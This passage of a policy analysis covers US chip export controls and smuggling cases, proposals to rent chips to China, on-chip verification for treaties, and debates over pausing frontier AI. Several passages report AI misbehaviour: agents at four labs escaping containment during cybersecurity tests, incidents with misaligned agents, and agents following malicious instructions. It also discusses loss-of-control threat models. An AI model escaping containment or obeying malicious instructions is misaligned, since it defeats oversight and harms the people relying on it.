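Nvidia has long played down chip smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said strict controls and the size of the equipment make smuggling impractical, according to *US Senators Demand Suspension of Nvidia Export Licences as Smuggling Case Unfolds* (2026). The company has also argued that illicit trade would burden its business. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and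 that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Later evidence has weakened the claim that smuggling is impractical. An indictment reported in March 2026 alleges that employees of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, illegally diverted $2.5 billion worth of them to China. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the Malaysian case, that would be about 50,000 chips, or fewer if the servers held newer models. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites another case that month, over an alleged plot to send China 600 chips worth $170 million. That comes to about $283,000 each, so the 600 were probably eight-chip servers rather than single chips. MacKenzie's *ARI to Congress*, a statement from an advocacy group that wants hearings on smuggling, cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in a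 single year.

These cases make a six-figure total for 2024 easier to believe, but they don't measure it, and indictments are only allegations. If the Supermicro allegations are true, they also suggest that the model is structured wrongly. The alleged scheme would be far bigger than the dealers in the model's main route, so a few large channels may matter more than dozens of small ones.

The Nvidia case has so far added little evidence of how many chips went missing. In November 2026 Huang admitted to an extramarital affair, reportedly with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) cites reports that the US government believes the executive spied for China. Huang resigned on 12 November. *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the board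 reinstated him less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened and the government gave assurances about national security. Nvidia then expanded its export compliance programmes. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants to know about "possible chip diversion".

The affair has had a much clearer effect on legislation. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026), issued the day Huang resigned, called on Congress to pass export controls in the annual defence bill.

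### The 140,000 figure and the Chip Security Act

By then the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, had cited the smuggling estimate in endorsing the Chip Security Act. It said that an "estimated 140,000 advanced chips" went to China in 2024, without giving a range. It added that the chips were powering Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs, whereas Grunewald and Fist had written that BIS would struggle to find out whether smuggled chips were supporting military projects. The lawmakers the Action Fund thanked included Raja Krishnamoorthi, who chaired CNAS's AI Governance Forum.

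The endorsement also describes the bill as requiring location verification, "a proven technology". The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It requires a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of becoming law, while the original bill allowed six months. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would count as such a mechanism and that the Commerce Department would choose among the options. Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating chips before a scheduled visit. The smugglers in Malaysia had planned for that kind of check, so their method could still largely work if the bill passed.

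As of early December 2026, the bill was close to passing. It is one of three chip measures that congressional leaders have agreed to include in the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the plan needed. Another of the three measures would ban for at least 18 months sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series.

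### Renting instead of selling

Cloud providers let customers use chips over the internet, so a Chinese company could rent access to chips instead of smuggling them. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), published by both CNAS and CSET, pointed out that US export controls did not cover this. The paper advised against controlling Chinese entities' cloud access under the existing rules, arguing that such controls would be unworkable and possibly harmful. CSET's version promised further research from both organisations. This paper is the clearest example of joint work on chips by CNAS and CSET, and there is little else. CSET gave BIS similar advice under its own name in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*.

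Egan and Heim began writing about the cloud together before Egan joined CNAS or Heim joined RAND. In 2023 they proposed "know your customer" checks, which would require cloud companies to identify anyone renting large amounts of compute, much as banks do with depositors. That December, they told BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* (Heim and Egan 2023) that renting out chips allows more precise control than exporting them. Heim was then at GovAI and Egan was a student at Harvard. Fist, at CNAS, also supported such checks, mainly as a way to find out how big the problem was.

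All three worked on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) with five co-authors, most of them at Oxford. Only Fist was at CNAS. The paper is about regulating AI in general, not just China. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that cloud companies should be legally required to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules.

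By August 2025 Egan was at CNAS and Heim at RAND, and they applied the idea to China in RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), a short commentary that CNAS reposted. Trump had just announced that Nvidia could sell H20s to China if it gave the US government 15% of the revenue. Egan and Heim argued that a sold chip cannot be taken back, while a cloud provider can cut off a renter at any time. Rental renewals also offer more chances to bargain than sales, since buyers replace chips only every three or four years. American companies would also earn money twice, when the cloud provider buys the chip and when it rents it out.

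The obvious objection is that a rented chip trains a model as well as a purchased one, and cutting off access later does not undo the training. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, if China is renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as reports suggest, renting would raise its access to advanced AI compute by about 60%. That amount is also nearly five times the median estimate for smuggling in 2024.

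Cloud providers also don't always know who their customers are. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* recounts that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and that this became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

Others objected that the United States should sell more chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), published the same day as the commentary, argues that denying China American chips will push it to develop better ones of its own. Renting chips only partly answers this objection, because the threat of a cut-off, which makes renting attractive to Washington, also gives Chinese companies a good reason to keep buying from Huawei.

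The Trump administration later chose to allow sales, announcing in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that, over objections from industry and foreign governments, the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control cloud access. Supporters of the bill say it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but let the same customer rent it. The bill could end the rentals that Egan and Heim recommend, but their argument also depends on a similar law, because renting out chips gives Washington little leverage unless it can legally cut off the renter.

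## Where their outlooks differ

Colleagues at the same think tank often disagree about AI, and the four organisations don't have four rival outlooks. The widest gap separates CNAS and RAND authors from people in the AI safety community who want to stop building more powerful AI altogether.

### Losing the race or losing control

On 17 August 2022, CNAS (2022) launched a project on "artificial intelligence safety and stability". The original project page, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*, warns that AI systems could fail in unexpected ways and that one country's military moves could make others less secure. CNAS has since replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name. The current page, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. On that page, CNAS thanks Coefficient Giving, a name the funder adopted in 2025, so the text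 was written in 2025 or later.

The current page lists loss of control over AI agents among the risks to reduce, along with biological weapons, cyberattacks and US-China competition itself, even though the new name could look like a retreat from the AI safety community's concerns. Britain's AI Safety Institute made a similar change and is now the AI Security Institute. Another aim on the page is to "preserve U.S. advantage and leverage" over computing hardware. The page therefore presents competition with China as both a danger to manage and a contest to win, and doesn't rank the two.

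Jacob Stokes doesn't rank them either in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes assumes AGI exists or soon will, and describes five ways it could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and knock-on political effects.

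Stokes argues that building AGI first would not automatically bring dominance, because a country might fail to turn it into wealth or power at a reasonable cost. Stokes also doubts that AGI guides China's AI developers as it does Silicon Valley's. Both points weaken the case for rushing, but the recommendations lean towards competition. Stokes wants Washington to talk to Beijing about AGI, but also to rehearse ways to stop China from developing it and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. None of the nine recommendations deals directly with how American companies should keep control of their own systems. A reader who fears loss of control most would add that these preparations would give Beijing more reason to hurry if it learned of them.

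Another CNAS author, Remler (2026), gives priority to the risks of Chinese AI. *Red Lines* criticises the Western AI community's "fixation on U.S. frontier systems", which Remler thinks inflates the risks of American AI and gives Chinese developers "a free pass". Remler's best argument is that a Chinese model able to run a cyber campaign is dangerous even if an American model is better. Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and Chinese law obliges them to help the intelligence services. Agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models.

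That last figure measures how easily people can misuse an agent. An agent that does something nobody asked for is a different problem, and American companies have it too. *Red Lines* came out in June 2026, and that summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that its agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to a report summary on CNAS's *AI Policy Lab*. All four companies operate under the rule of law that Remler treats as a safeguard. Coefficient Giving, the AI safety community's biggest funder, paid for Remler's report, which is some evidence that its funding doesn't determine an author's conclusions.

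*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan and colleagues, argues that managing AI's risks is a condition of American leadership. It warns that a bad AI accident could provoke a backlash like the one against nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, US approvals for new reactors stopped for more than 30 years, although Three Mile Island killed nobody. The paper calls on officials to draft a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail, and to work with other countries, including adversaries, on responding to incidents.

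They also warn against heavy regulation, citing Europe, whose organisations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 and 5.2% in 2024. The EU's AI Act became law only in 2024, so it can't explain much of that fall, though Egan and colleagues also blame older rules on data and digital markets. The nuclear comparison has a bigger weakness, because it treats an AI disaster as a setback from which the industry might take decades to recover, while the AI safety community's worst case is a disaster from which humanity would never recover.

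CNAS has also reposted commentaries that are more skeptical about AGI. One in The Dispatch (2025) recommends humility because "no one knows whether AGI is possible". Another in The Center Square (2025) criticizes AI companies for feeding the sense that AGI is imminent and calls for evidence-based plans for adopting existing tools.

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats an all-out race to AGI as a national security risk in its own right. Frelinger and Mueller argue that states race because they expect whoever builds AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. The idea draws on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive an attack made striking first less tempting.

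Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, go further towards treating the two dangers as one. They argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful agency alongside it, and that building a world where they do requires enough stability among rivals. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents papers, commissioned jointly with RAND, with differing views on whether the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous.

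People at CNAS therefore also disagree about which danger comes first. Stokes, who doubts that first place guarantees dominance, is closer in outlook to Frelinger and Mueller at RAND than to Remler.

### What chip controls are for

Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist, then at CNAS, wanted chips to prove their location so that US officials could catch smugglers. Rival governments could use similar features to check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI. Onni Aarne has worked on both uses, first in CNAS's on-chip governance report and then with James Petrie in a study for the British research agency ARIA.

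*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an extra processor that would sit beside each AI chip and let others verify what the chip has done and will do. Governments could use it to check that AI training in data centres follows agreed safety rules, or to make credible promises about military AI.

The two uses need different designs because different people have to trust the chip. An export control can work if only Washington trusts the chip, but a treaty requires Beijing to trust it too, and Beijing would hardly accept a chip that an American official could switch off. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit deliberate flaws in a licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips, and they mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

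They suggest three ways to build trust:

- International experts could review an existing design. This would be quick, but commercial designs rarely have to resist a hostile state.
- Rivals could design the security features together and justify every choice to each other, which would make a hidden back door much harder to slip in.
- Each bloc could supply its own security processor. Every output would pass through both, and the device would lock if they disagreed.

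In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, the third option might raise the cost of the security features from 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. All three options would need an international body to oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, while intelligence agencies looked for cheating. Some chips would escape the system, but probably too few to train the most powerful models.

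Timing is a serious difficulty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. The earlier CNAS report estimated that development alone would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites a further four years for the chips to become widespread. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make controls on a few manufacturers less effective. But Ansari also argues that treaty chips need only reveal tampering, not prevent it, which is the standard nuclear inspectors work to.

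RAND's work on hardware includes cheaper options. According to Ansari, a RAND study notes that Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own calculations, so a licence could cap the number. Ansari considers this the weakest approach against a determined cheat, because the chip's firmware can access the counters and Nvidia built them for debugging. A second RAND study looks at how to recognise AI work from the mix of instructions a chip runs.

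Lennart Heim has put more weight on tools that already exist. He and his co-authors rated cloud companies' existing usage and billing records as "highly feasible" for regulators to use, while Ansari lists on-chip counting among the mechanisms that still need research. That is a reason to be cautious about basing policy on chip features before they work. The cloud records, however, don't cover chips that a developer owns and runs privately.

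These differences are not simply differences between organisations. Egan and Fist, who both worked on export policy at CNAS, discussed verification technology in *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them* (2026), an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention. The same person can want chips that help detect smuggling now and chips that support a treaty later, though the first kind may make the treaty harder to negotiate.

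### How many chips to sell to China

The best argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades improving CUDA, the software that programmers use to run its chips. Engineers who know CUDA tend to keep buying Nvidia's chips, and money that Chinese companies spend on them doesn't go to Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

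CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), a commentary first published by Just Security, sees some merit in the argument that chip sales keep China dependent on U.S. technology. But it compares a chip to a generator, whose maker doesn't control what it powers and whose owner can replace it later. Anthropic has moved most of its computing away from Nvidia's chips, and Google trains its Gemini models on its own. If they could move away from Nvidia without political pressure, Chinese companies under pressure from Beijing probably can too.

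The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic and Google had excellent alternatives to Nvidia, while Chinese companies have weaker ones and may take longer to switch. But that dependence comes from a shortage of good Chinese chips, which the Chinese government is already spending heavily to end, whether or not the US allows Nvidia to sell there.

Other CNAS authors also want tight limits. Stokes recommends keeping American technology from aiding China's AI development, and Egan and James Sanders argue against selling China the H200 in CNAS (2026). Jason Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", the Washington Examiner reports. Heim's proposal to rent chips to China instead of selling them is milder, but he wrote it with Egan, so it doesn't show a difference between RAND and CNAS.

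People from CSET have taken different positions on how far controls should reach. Ben Buchanan helped design the original chip limits, and the 2023 paper from CSET and CNAS advised against using the existing rules to control Chinese access to cloud computing. These positions are compatible, since a government can reasonably ban the sale of a chip and still doubt that it can police everyone who rents one. BIS issued an interim rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, so it must now deal with the practical problems the paper raised.

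The larger disagreement is over what the controls should eventually achieve. The Washington Examiner notes that national security hawks and effective altruists both tend to support them. Hawks want to hold back China's military. Many effective altruists share that aim but also worry that Chinese AI research lacks guardrails. If Beijing offered a credible safety agreement, someone who mainly feared losing control of AI might give up the controls in exchange, but someone who mainly wanted an American lead would keep them.

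In the Lawfare article *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib proposes that Washington use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, and give up the throttling in exchange for a slowdown.

### Slowing down or stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000 and now based in Berkeley, worked for most of its history on the technical problem of controlling very capable AI. It has moved towards policy since 2023 because it thinks nobody is close to solving that problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out MIRI's research agenda and calls human extinction a likely result of the present course.

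They propose two steps. Governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They would later use it to halt frontier work until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to resume, possibly after decades. Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three others:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
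|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to reach advanced AI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means a bad state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. They follow largely from the belief that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at everything that matters strategically, would escape control by default. Someone who thinks control is achievable would rate the American project as much less risky.

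The strongest part of their case doesn't depend on that belief. People who disagree about whether to stop AI can still agree that the ability to stop it would be useful. Enforcement would be the main difficulty. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. A later MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the computation used in each training run and tracks chips to check compliance, while letting people keep using current AI.

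More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies backed a milder idea in July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), where Fist works. They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Pacing means running research below full speed while people continue to use the results. After a series of incidents with misaligned agents, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also backed the idea.

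A CNAS commentary predicted that the coming summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would disappoint. Its title, "U.S.-China AI Agreements Need Verification, Not Trust", sets a condition for a deal but doesn't reject one, which is consistent with Egan and Fist's work on verification. CNAS is also linked to the companies asking for a slowdown through Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, who is an adjunct fellow at CNAS. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification and on guidelines for automated research.

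Whether the United States could slow down alone depends on how large its lead is. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an article for the research group Forethought, argues that it could. The American lead in research is only a few months, but the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that should last for years. Strict export controls would help protect that advantage, so people who want to slow American research also have a reason to support them.

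In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks domestic pacing is far from enough. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so China would have to slow down too. Lifland wants an immediate pause and hard bargaining for an international deal. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

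Much of this dispute depends on how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI. If it took one or two years, Parrack's cushion might be enough. If it took ten, the United States would need China's agreement or have to accept the risk. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, even Lifland would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". That fallback is closer to the CNAS authors' concerns than the call for a pause suggests.

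The disagreement over halting AI is partly between organisations. MIRI wants a global halt and Lifland wants a pause, while Stokes, Egan, Remler, Frelinger and Mueller propose ways to manage continued development.

### Does national security language feed the race?

Some in the AI safety community object that describing AI as a national security asset increases the danger. If officials believe that AI will decide who dominates the world, they will want to build it first and tolerate more risk to do so. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control and war as high for an American government AI project. Frelinger and Mueller agree that the belief that the winner will gain a decisive advantage drives the race, and Egan and colleagues concede that competition with China will probably push companies to weaken their safeguards.

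The usual reply is that government officials listen to national security arguments. Barnett and Scher themselves address their agenda partly to the "US National Security community", and tell sceptics that an off switch would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly warned about Chinese missile simulations when it backed the Chip Security Act.

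The record partly supports the reply. Chip tracking was a specialist proposal in 2023, and by December 2026 it was part of a defence bill that Congress was close to passing. But the bill's chip measures restrict China's access to compute and leave American developers as free to race as before. Officials have been more willing to accept the safety community's advice when it also weakens a rival. Tracking could still help verify a treaty one day, if the Chinese government can be persuaded to trust a system that Congress designed to catch Chinese smugglers.
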